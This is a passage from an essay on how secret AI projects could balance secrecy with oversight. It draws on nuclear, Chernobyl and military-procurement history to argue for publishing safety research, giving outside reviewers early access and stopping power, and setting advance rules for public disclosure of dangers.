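Two extra months might be worth this if the project used them to fix a dangerous fault. But classifying everything would also make the fault harder to find. The Soviet designers who knew about the Chernobyl reactor's faults did not make sure its operators understood them, and outside specialists could not intervene.

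Publishing safety research while protecting model weights avoids much of this problem. American nuclear laboratories did something similar in the 1950s when they published their guide to preventing accidental chain reactions but kept bomb designs secret. Safety research is harder to separate from sensitive work in AI, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a rival. Some test results could also help criminals get around a model's safeguards, so a company might need to fix a weakness before publishing it. Even so, this approach keeps most of the benefits of openness while protecting against the theft of a finished model.

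Cleared outside reviewers are the better choice for work that the government insists on keeping secret. Gary Christle estimated the A-12's overrun within a day or two of seeing the figures, but he got access two years late and his superior did not act on the warning. Reviewers of a secret AI project would need access from the start and a way to stop work they considered dangerous. One group of reviewers would not be enough, since nobody else could check its judgment. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, but the announcement does not mention a power to stop a training run.

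Reviewers with security clearances would not be enough to protect people outside a secret AI project. Many officials knew that nuclear tests were spreading radioactive iodine, but families went on giving their children contaminated milk because nobody warned them. The project would also need a rule, set in advance, about which dangers it must make public.
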